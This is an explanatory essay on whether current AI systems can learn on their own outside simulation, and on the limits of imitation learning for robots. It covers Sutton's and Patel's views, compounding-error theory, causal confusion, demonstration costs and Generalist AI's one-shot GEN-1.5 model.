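# Can current AI systems gather knowledge and skills on their own outside simulations, and what limits training by demonstration?

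## The claim and the questions that test it

Machine learning systems get most of their abilities from records of what people have done. A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. A robot that clears tables or folds laundry usually starts by learning from recordings of people steering it, or a similar robot, through the job. In an older line of research, the system makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. The best-known successes of this approach came in board and video games, where a program could play millions of rounds in software at almost no cost.

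This history has led to a common claim about the field. In its strongest form, the claim is that today's AI systems copy narrow skills from people and have no general mechanism for finding new knowledge outside simulation, keeping it, and using it to learn more. The researcher most closely associated with this view is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton's own position is narrower than this strong form in some respects, and his critics accept more of his position than one might expect.

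### The basic terms, with a dishwasher

Suppose a robot with two arms and a few cameras has the job of loading a dishwasher. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement. The *weights* are the numbers inside the policy that training changes. Once the weights stop changing, the model is *frozen*, and the robot uses the same policy for its thousandth load as for its first.

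A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing the task, often by steering the robot's own arms. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce the actions in the demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the person's movement from the picture at each instant of the recording. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, behaviour cloning seeks the weights that maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation and action. This sum does not depend on whether the task succeeded, for example whether the plate ended up in the rack.

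*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the policy on the outcomes of its own attempts. Each outcome receives a numerical *reward*, such as 1 if the plate stands unbroken in the rack and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy's weights to maximize the expected total reward over an attempt, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. This objective doesn't depend on human demonstrations, so the robot could in principle learn to load plates in a way nobody ever has. But RL requires a great many attempts, most of the early ones fail, and someone has to clean up after the failures.

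*Simulation* avoids broken plates because a program computes what the robot arms and dishes would do. The program runs faster than real time and can restart on command, but its plates don't slip exactly as real ones do. Learning *outside simulation* means learning from the physical world, or from live systems and people, where attempts take real time and can't be undone on command.

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and an instruction such as "load the dishwasher" and outputs robot movements. Some large models can also learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. A model with this ability may be able to load an unfamiliar rack if it is given a recording of someone doing so, but only while the recording stays in its input.

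### The argument from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the fullest written case for learning from experience. David Silver is known for work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play Go better than any person. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that copying existing human work cannot produce a proof that nobody has found yet.

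Silver and Sutton see another limit in how developers score answers. If an expert rates a model's proposal before anyone has acted on it, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want *grounded* rewards instead, which come from the environment after the action. In their example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is measuring a consequence of the recipe, while an expert who approves the recipe beforehand is guessing. The report still comes from a person, so they add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but much of that experience involves people.

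They also give a historical version of the argument. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Each change in thinking required hypotheses, experiments and results. They argue that to make such changes, a learner would need to learn from one long stream of experience rather than short conversations. It would act and observe through more than text, get its rewards from the environment, and plan by predicting how its actions will affect the world.

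Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. AlphaProof did outgrow its human data, but under favorable conditions. The checker is software that judges every step without error, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier, game-playing generation of RL never crossed from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards ill-defined. They say the field gained generality when it turned to human data, but lost an agent's ability to "self-discover its own knowledge". Their examples for the physical world, health assistants and laboratory agents, are forecasts.

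Sutton put the case more sharply in a September 2025 interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that a language model learns from examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it, and that in ordinary use it gets no signal about whether its output was right. A true learner, in his view, predicts what will follow from an action, sees what does follow, and corrects itself, so its knowledge consists of statements it can check against its own experience. Patel objected that models do detect errors and change course while working through a problem. Sutton answered that an unexpected event leaves no lasting change in the model.

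Patel then argued that models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, while it has to learn the consequences of actions in the empirical world. If he is right, even many new theorems would not be evidence for or against the part of the claim about the physical world.

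Sutton made a related concession in a 2026 speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He breaks discovery into three steps: variation (producing many possibilities), evaluation (finding out which ones work) and selective retention (keeping those). A purely generative model has variation because its output is partly random, but it has no means of evaluation while it runs. A person can supply the evaluation, as when a user picks the best of ten images, but only a system with an explicit goal to evaluate against will be fully autonomous. Sutton counts AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems that already produce results both novel and good. His criticism is therefore aimed at "ordinary" generative AI, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) points out, and may not apply to a language model with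 a verifier or RL attached. The Decoder considers it still open how well such combinations work beyond games, programs and other easily testable tasks.

Sutton wants a learner that also sets its own problems. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he illustrated this at MIT with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to find out what each one does. His proposed design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), works in a cycle. The agent forms a sub-problem from each feature it picks out in its experience. Solving the sub-problem produces an option, roughly a reusable way of behaving. Each option then adds to the agent's model of what its actions lead to. Sutton argues that all this has to happen during use because the world is too big to put into the agent beforehand.

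No large working example of OaK exists. It needs networks that keep learning reliably without losing old knowledge, and Sutton said in the lecture that The Tech reported, "I just want to acknowledge we don't have it yet". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a similar admission from a lecture in Singapore a year earlier, that most existing RL algorithms cannot learn continually either. These admissions are slightly at odds with the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton said they believed that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. By July 2026 Sutton was calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His new company, Oak Lab, is trying to develop those ideas. The criticism of existing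 systems is therefore better supported at present than the proposed replacement.

### Patel's reply, and where the two sides part

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, his October 2025 reply, Patel first conceded that developers spend most of a language model's computing power on running it, and that it learns nothing while it runs. He also granted that even the RL applied to language models takes place in practice environments that people built to teach skills that people picked. But he disagreed that imitation and RL are rivals. In his view, imitation supplies a *prior*, a starting stock of reasonable guesses, without which RL on hard problems would never get started.

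RL can only strengthen behavior that worked, so a robot learning to load a dishwasher by RL has to succeed on some attempts. If a policy succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. A robot that moves its joints at random might need billions of tries before it happens to put a plate in the rack. A robot that has copied some demonstrations and succeeds one time in five needs about five. A reward for partial progress shortens the wait, but somebody has to design it. Patel makes the same point about the language models that won Olympiad gold and wrote whole applications, arguing that nobody could have trained them to do that by RL from scratch. This is a claim about what is feasible, not a proof, but the arithmetic supports it.

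Both sides cite the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo began with human games, while AlphaZero began with only the rules and became the stronger player. Sutton takes this as evidence that human knowledge holds a system back. Patel answers that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games had not prevented it from succeeding. I think the example favours Patel somewhat more when a system has to learn outside a simulation. AlphaZero could start from nothing because a game of Go in software takes very little time and few resources, but a robot in a kitchen can't practise that easily.

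Patel also describes imitation as a kind of RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one word and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the true one. This is the weaker part of the reply, because the reward measures agreement with a person, not success in the world. Patel accepts this, and says the important question is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from real outcomes.

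Patel also sees flaws in current systems. An RL attempt may run to tens of thousands of words and end in a single verdict of right or wrong, which carries very little information, while an animal learns from everything it sees along the way. Patel agrees with Sutton that these systems don't learn continually, learn too little from each example, and depend on human data that will run out. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were building skills such as using a web browser or Excel into their models through specially made practice environments. He argued that this approach would have no future if the companies were close to building a system that learns as humans do.

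The two sides agree that a capable system must learn from the consequences of its own actions, and that a frozen language model does not. They disagree about what to do with the model that imitation has produced, which Sutton considers a dead end and Patel considers a first stage. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect methods that improve with more computation. He called that explanation speculation. He described the pattern itself in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", and called it an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

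The gap has since narrowed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. Javed, the other founder of Oak Lab, went further, saying, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." They object that the model's weights never change once people are using it. Javed allowed a partial exception for the software company Cursor, which updates the weights of its code-completion model based on users' behaviour. But those updates pool data from a great many people, and one person still cannot teach the model something specific.

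A smaller, more technical disagreement is whether existing models can be adapted to keep learning. Javed does not believe that Oak Lab's methods could be used to keep updating an existing model. He told Sequoia Capital that the network would have to learn how to learn while it acquires its first knowledge, so developers would have to train a new one from the beginning. Patel thinks that fairly simple additions to existing models might be enough, such as letting a model decide when to train itself on what it has just seen, though he says he is agnostic about how well this would work. If a robot that began by copying people could keep learning from its own attempts for months, starting from its original weights, that would support Patel's view, while repeated failures by such robots would support Javed's.

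Byrnes (2026) makes a related but stronger claim in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, that imitation cannot teach a model to keep learning, however much text fits into its input. Byrnes leaves open that engineers could write code that gathers new data and retrains the model in a loop, but the continual learning would then come from the loop and not from imitation. This is compatible with Patel's view, which needs imitation only as a starting point.

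### Three achievements and six questions

The claim treats three achievements as one, though they often occur separately. A robot that breaks fewer plates in its second month than in its first has got better at a known task. If it works out how to clean the dishwasher's filter without being shown, it has acquired a skill that is new to it but that millions of people already have. If it finds a way of stacking that gets dishes cleaner than any arrangement people have tried, it has discovered something nobody knew.

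Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A program can prove a new theorem without getting better at mathematics, and a robot can improve at loading plates for a year without attempting anything else. Sutton's baby with the toys acquires skills quickly but discovers nothing new to the world. The three-step account of discovery, in which a learner tries things and keeps what works, covers both the baby and the scientist, so it is easy to confuse acquiring skills with making new discoveries.

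Six questions help to sort out what a given system has done.

1. Where did the learning happen? A kitchen, a live website and a simulator differ in what an attempt costs and in whether anyone can undo it. A proof checker is an odd case: it does not approximate anything, so its verdicts are exact, but attempts are as cheap and repeatable as in a simulator.

2. Who chose the task? If an engineer wrote "load the dishwasher" and the robot practised until it could, the robot learned from experience without deciding what was worth learning. Sutton's standard is higher, since the agent has to generate its own sub-problems.

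3. Who judged the result? A camera that detects an upright plate, a model that scores a video and a person who presses a button can all provide a reward. A person's verdict may be perfectly well grounded, as with the cake, but it takes that person's time at every attempt.

4. Who reset the scene or corrected the robot? An *intervention* is any moment when a person must step in before learning can go on. A robot that "practised alone all night" while a technician put the plates back on the counter every two minutes did not practise alone.

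5. What did the system keep? The gain may sit in changed weights, in a *skill library* (a store of programs or written instructions that the system consults later), or only in the current input. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the input as a form of RL, while Sutton and Javed insist on changing weights. For accumulation the practical test is whether the gain is still there next week, and whether older skills have survived alongside it.

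6. Did it speed up later learning? This is *transfer*, the effect of learning one task on another, and it separates a growing body of knowledge from a pile of unrelated tricks. Sutton told Patel flatly that "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that where models do generalise well, researchers have tinkered until they did. Patel cited the progress of language models from sums to Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what those models had already seen in training. With a robot, an experimenter can control for that: teach filter-cleaning to one robot that has learned to load the dishwasher and to another that has not, and count how many attempts each one needs.

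## Why copying demonstrations falls short

Patel's defense of imitation as a first stage leaves open how far a robot can get by imitation alone. A robot that has copied a few hundred dishwasher loads can usually do some loads by itself, but it also fails in ways its teachers never did. One reason is mathematical and applies to any task with many steps. The other reasons are what recordings of people leave out and how much they cost.

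### How a small error grows

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the behaviour-cloning objective in roughly this form:

π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, π* is the expert whose actions the policy copies, and ℓ(s, π) measures how much the policy's action in state s differs from the expert's. Maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions is the case where ℓ is −log π(a | s). The distribution d(π*) describes the states that the expert passes through, and training makes the error small on average in those states. But a robot working alone passes through the states that its own actions lead to, which the objective does not take into account.

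Suppose the person always lowered the plate from straight above its slot, and the policy trained to copy them drifts a centimetre to the left. No recording shows a plate in that position, so the policy has to extrapolate, and its next movement will probably be worse, taking the arm even further from anything in the recordings. The person could easily have corrected the drift but never needed to, so the recordings don't show how.

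Ross and Bagnell had already shown how bad this can get. Let an attempt last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy has a probability of about ε of leaving the expert's path at each of T steps. In the worst case, every later step then incurs the maximum loss of 1, adding as much as T to the total. The expected added loss over all T steps can therefore reach about T²ε.

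For ε = 0.001 and T = 500, which is 50 seconds of movement at ten steps a second, the bound is 250. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time could still go wrong on half of its steps. In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is about 92 for the same ε and T.

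Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The expert records some demonstrations, and the developers train a policy on them. They then let this policy act, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken there. The developers add these labelled states to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat the cycle. The drifted plate now appears in the data along with the right correction. The bound for DAgger, leaving out a constant, is

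J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give 0.5 instead of 250. Both figures are worst-case bounds, not forecasts of how often a robot will fail.

The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. If the wrong action breaks the plate, no expert can undo the damage, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. ε also has a slightly different meaning for DAgger, because it is the average error over the states the learner reaches. Those states are messier than the expert's, so the error may well be larger.

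People find it awkward to label someone else's movements instant by instant, so robot teams often use a variant called human-gated DAgger, in which an operator watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail. In a test reported in *I3L* (2026), three operators each corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang up mugs, over three rounds of 25 episodes. The cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The final figures include the first round, so they overstate how much help the later rounds needed. Even so, about half of all episodes needed a takeover.

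The work can be tedious even when a program supplies the corrections. For *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the researchers ran three rounds of experiments, and in each round they ran every policy until it had failed 50 times. For each failure, a person marked when the policy first went off course.

### Why newer theory points both ways

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under some conditions the bound on how much worse a copy does than the expert doesn't depend explicitly on the length of the task. They count errors per attempt, not per step. If ρ is the probability that the copy departs from the expert at least once during an attempt, and R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, the copy loses at most Rρ compared with the expert. Up to the first departure, the copy and a deterministic expert pass through the same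 states, so ρ is the same whether measured on the expert's attempts or the copy's, and the mismatch between their states adds no further loss.

If all one knows is a per-step error of ε, ρ can be as large as Tε. With a reward at every step, R can be as large as T, and the old T²ε comes back. But Foster and colleagues prove that training on log-probabilities pushes ρ itself down as the number of demonstrations n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy of a deterministic expert loses no more than

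8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. T doesn't appear, provided that R doesn't grow with T, as when the robot earns a single reward for a loaded dishwasher. The candidate policies must also include the expert, and they must use the same weights at every step, because otherwise log |Π| grows with the length of the task. If every step carries a reward, the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T². Under these assumptions DAgger has no general advantage over plain cloning.

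In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for robots. They study stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, and experts that are smooth and deterministic. Even there, they construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic copy makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step enlarged a deviation by 2%, a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to 20 centimetres after 500 steps.

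The proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would copy the experts poorly. A policy that copies well on the recorded data must destabilise at least one system, and small errors then compound.

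The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. A language model can pick exactly the word that a person wrote, so ρ can get close to zero. A robot arm almost never reproduces a joint angle exactly. By the same measure, it departs from the expert at the first step of every attempt, so ρ is 1 and the bound of Foster and colleagues guarantees nothing. For an arm, it is more useful to measure how far it is from the expert and whether its next action shrinks or enlarges that deviation. The deviation does not always grow exponentially, however. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walker with continuous actions, and the policy trained to copy the expert got no worse on longer tasks.

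The assumption that the candidate policies include the expert is doubtful for robots too, since a person relies on touch, memory and a better view than the cameras have. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this matters a lot. When the researchers varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps, cloning performed much worse on long tasks, while DAgger's performance fell less. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Theoretical work surveyed in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also finds that errors start to amplify again when the learner cannot represent the expert. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), copying recordings of a noisy expert can also require exponentially more data as tasks get longer, while asking the expert during training avoids this.

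Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around their own result. One is to predict a *chunk* of several actions and carry them out before using a new observation. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. Nearly all large robot policies now use chunks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found on 90 simulated tasks that a policy choosing one action at a time from an old observation did as well as one using chunks. Human reactions lag, and the recorded action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. Both chunks and delayed policies reduce compounding errors. Where delay didn't explain the whole benefit of chunks, the rest looked like the gain from combining several models.

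### What the recordings leave out

A policy can match the recordings closely for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light only comes on after braking. Relying on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause is called *causal confusion*.

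The paper also reports figures from an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human actions better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the policy without the path. A driver who is going straight usually keeps going straight, so a policy can do well on the recordings by repeating whatever the car was just doing.

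De Haan and colleagues address this by training one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden. To find out which inputs matter, they then try different subsets in the environment or ask an expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. Other researchers mask objects at random during training or, as in *GABRIL* (2025), use records of where people looked. Larger data sets don't automatically solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces similar shortcuts to data sets made up of separate parts, each with little variety. If one laboratory films only cups, always from the left, and another films only bowls, always from the right, a policy can tell the tasks apart by the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

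Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call this family of problems "a standing hazard", and they found a new problem of this kind. They wanted to leave a large robot model frozen and train a small module to correct it, using the difference between the operator's action and the model's. They prove that if the module sees what the large model was about to do, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because it can cancel the model's action and start again. A small module can't do that well from a few corrections. Hiding the model's action from the module solved the problem. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, from 10.0% to 53.3%.

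The low starting point illustrates another gap in demonstrations, which normally show only successes. If a person places 500 plates in their slots without chipping one, the data don't show what happens when a plate goes in five millimetres too far to the left. The training objective also treats a five-millimetre error at the slot as no worse than one in mid-air. Guo and colleagues argue that this is why robot models get the broad movement right and then fail at the final contact.

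Adding failed attempts to the recordings wouldn't help by itself, because behaviour cloning would copy the failures too. Training would also need a signal showing which attempts went badly, as RL methods have. An easier partial remedy is to record recoveries, for instance by having the operator start with the plate in an awkward position. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the worst compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends exploratory data alongside action chunking.

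People also solve the same problem in different ways. If half the operators move the plate to the left of a wine glass and half to the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error will average the two paths and hit the glass. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) gives a standard example of a robot arm that can put its hand in the same place using separate sets of joint angles. The usual remedy is a *generative policy*, such as a diffusion policy, which represents a distribution of actions and picks one.

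This explanation is correct in principle, but it may not matter much on current tests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared generative policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both. The generative policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, most of which needed high precision. Where two routes were equally good, the researchers found one cluster of actions instead of two. Averaging 64 samples lowered success only from 0.97 to 0.95 on one task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on another, though it should have lowered it much more if the policy had learned separate strategies. They attribute the generative policies' advantage to computing the action in several steps, with noise added in training.

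The older explanation may still be partly right. In one of their experiments, replacing the human recordings with those of a deterministic policy shrank the generative policies' lead from 0.20 to 0.08, so variation between human demonstrations may account for part of that lead. Benchmarks may also contain less of this variation than households, where people load a dishwasher in many different orders.

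Cameras capture almost nothing about touch. A plate resting on a prong can look the same as one properly seated, though a person would feel the difference. Instrumental's *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* makes this objection to first-person video, which shows what a task looks like but not how hard to push. Steering a robot remotely, or *teleoperation*, can record forces, but Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that the operators often can't feel the object, so their movements don't respond to those forces. Tao (2025), in *Towards Scaling Embodied Data for Robot Learning*, describes a low-cost system that passes forces back to the operator's hands, and a training schedule that teaches policies to combine force and vision.

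What the operator sees also matters, because demonstrations that seem consistent to the operator look inconsistent in training if they rely on cues the policy never receives. In the user study in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), the demonstrations one group of novices gave of placing a mug produced the weakest policy when it received one kind of input and the strongest when it received another. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends partly on which policy will learn from it.

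### Can a copy beat its teachers?

Policies trained on demonstrations often learn to move slowly, because operators move slowly when they steer a robot and novices hesitate. This seems to support the common objection that a copy can never be better than the person it copies, but changing the timing of the recordings can make the policy faster. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict how fast the quicker demonstrators would move along a given path, then retimed the recordings to match without changing the paths. The resulting policy stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials. A policy trained on only the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30.

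Other methods also produce policies that work faster than the people who recorded the demonstrations. *SAIL* (2025) reports up to 3.2 times demonstration speed on real robots, and *DemoSpeedup* (2025) up to 3 times. Some of the DemoSpeedup policies succeeded more often than slow ones, because a faster attempt involves fewer decisions and so fewer chances to go wrong. The operator's pace is therefore not a hard limit, but engineers had to decide that the slow pace was a flaw in the data and correct it, because the cloning objective does not favour faster attempts.

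In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict moves in human chess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. Networks that had seen only players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500, although they received no rewards and did not practise.

They did it by something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each of many players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of various mistakes. A network that samples moves in the same proportions will find the best move 40% of the time too. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a network that copies its teachers this faithfully never does better than the best of them. But if the network always plays the most common move, it finds the best one every time. In practice, developers get this effect by lowering the *temperature*,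 a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output.

The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them, which Zhang and colleagues link to less diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cancelling out of mistakes skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other effects. In skill selection, the model follows whichever source is good at the current problem, and in skill generalisation it combines what different sources know.

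The claim that a copy can't outperform its demonstrators is false in general, but much of it holds for robots. Training on many operators' demonstrations can average out one operator's tremor and another's bad aim, but not errors that everyone makes. Teleoperation slows all operators and deprives them of touch, so it skews their demonstrations in the same direction. Combining demonstrations also can't produce a way of stacking plates that nobody has tried.

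A robot usually has to try things itself to get past limits that all its demonstrations share. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider an arm that can move freely but is demonstrated with a joystick that moves it only in a flat plane. Instead of copying the operator's actions, their method uses the demonstrations to estimate how close each state is to the goal, then rewards the robot for finding shorter routes. The robot finished tasks faster than it did with common imitation methods. The demonstrations still define the goal, but the improvement comes from the robot's own attempts.

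### What demonstrations cost

Language models could start with text that people had already written. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text. Potter notes that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Companies have to make their own. In *GEN-1*, its announcement of a robot model, Generalist AI reports a data set of half a million hours of real-world recordings and says that the model still "does not solve all tasks". NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) relies on people instead of robots, using more than 20,000 hours of first-person video labelled with the camera wearers' actions.

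Teleoperation is an expensive way to collect data. *AoE* (2026) puts the equipment for one person at more than $50,000, compared with $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper with a camera and more than $2,000 for wearable sensors. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives a market price in China of 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour of recorded robot movement. Estimates of the labour cost alone, based on disclosures by the robot maker AgiBot, range from 265 to 2,244 yuan per recorded hour, so some suppliers may be selling at a loss. At the market price, half a million hours would cost 250 to 500 million yuan.

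The people who steer the robots earn only 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift. If wages like these make up most of the labour cost, even the lowest estimate implies about ten paid hours for each hour of data. That fits Potter's understanding that only a fraction of teleoperation recordings are useful.

More hours of demonstrations also help less if they all come from the same place. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance in new places and with new objects followed an approximate power law, Y = βX^α, where X is the number of training environments, objects or pairs of the two. With the number of environments and objects fixed, the study found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations. A thousand more demonstrations in one kitchen may therefore do little to help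 a robot work in a different kitchen.

For one task, arranging a computer mouse, they predicted that reaching a normalised score of 0.99 in unfamiliar settings would take 1,191 different pairs of environment and object. They extrapolated from a curve with six data points, so the exact number is unreliable. But it suggests how much variety a robot may need to learn a single simple skill in isolation, without a large pretrained model.

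Pretraining spreads this effort over many tasks. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist AI claims that its models improve predictably with more data and computation, as language models did. Its later model, GEN-1.5, can pick up a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, which the company attributes to pretraining on large-scale physical experience.

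In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects such pretraining to continue but doubts that imitation and fine-tuning will ever make robots reliable enough. People would have to correct the model by hand for every new task, which Vedder considers untenable. Vedder would rather have robots practise by RL in simulation.

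## One demonstration as a prompt: GEN-1.5

GEN-1.5, which Generalist AI announced in August 2026, is the best evidence against Vedder's doubts about imitation. It attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with its weights unchanged. If a model trained on recordings of people can pick up tasks this quickly, demonstrations look much less expensive, because a company collects most of them once and reuses them for every later task.

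GEN-1, the model's predecessor from April 2026, had already provided some evidence for this. Generalist pretrained it without robot data, on recordings of people's activities from cheap wearable devices, then adapted it to each task with about an hour of robot data. The company reports an average success rate of 99% on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), compared with 64% for the older GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

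The gap between 19% and 64% is the most informative, because those two models differ mainly in pretraining. GEN-1 also had RL and other improvements, so its further gain can't be attributed to the data alone. If the company's own tests are reliable, these results are an example of the transfer that Sutton said was missing.

### How the prompt works

GEN-1.5 takes in video, language and readings from the robot's sensors, and outputs movements at 100 steps a second. Its context, the input it can draw on at any moment, covers 30 seconds. As Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains, an operator places a recording of the task in this window, and the robot's current observations fill the rest. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what is happening now. The policy then has roughly this form:

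a_t ~ π_θ(a | D, o_{t−k}, …, o_t)

Here D is the demonstration, o_{t−k} to o_t are the recent observations that still fit in the window, and θ are the weights, which stay fixed. D usually contains movements as well as sensor data. People record it with a pair of handheld grippers or reuse a recording of the robot's own earlier attempt.

Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from prompts. During pretraining, the model predicted actions in randomly chosen, continuous stretches of activity, which never jumped from a demonstration to a different scene. One hypothesis Generalist offers is that the model can learn from prompts because physical work is repetitive. To predict the next movement of someone packing boxes, a model has to recognise the cycle and continue it with a box in a slightly different position. A demonstration followed by a new scene may resemble the start of such a cycle.

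### Ten short tasks

The tests covered ten tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist also tried *fine-tuning*, which changes the weights using data from the new task. A gradient step updates all the weights once, in a direction that reduces the model's prediction error.

| Method | Data for the new task | Gradient steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
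| Demonstration in the context | 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| Minimal fine-tuning | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5%, one held-out task |
| Brief fine-tuning | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83%, average of ten tasks |

Even the last row shows far fewer steps than the tens of thousands earlier robot models typically needed to learn a task. The prompt alone sometimes worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data, but prompted skills are generally more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

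These success rates are still low for household work, which requires many short actions in a row. If loading a dishwasher took ten such actions, each with an independent 59% chance of success, the robot would complete all ten about 0.5% of the time. At 83%, it would complete them about 16% of the time. A robot that notices a failed grasp and tries again, as GEN-1.5 sometimes does, would do better.

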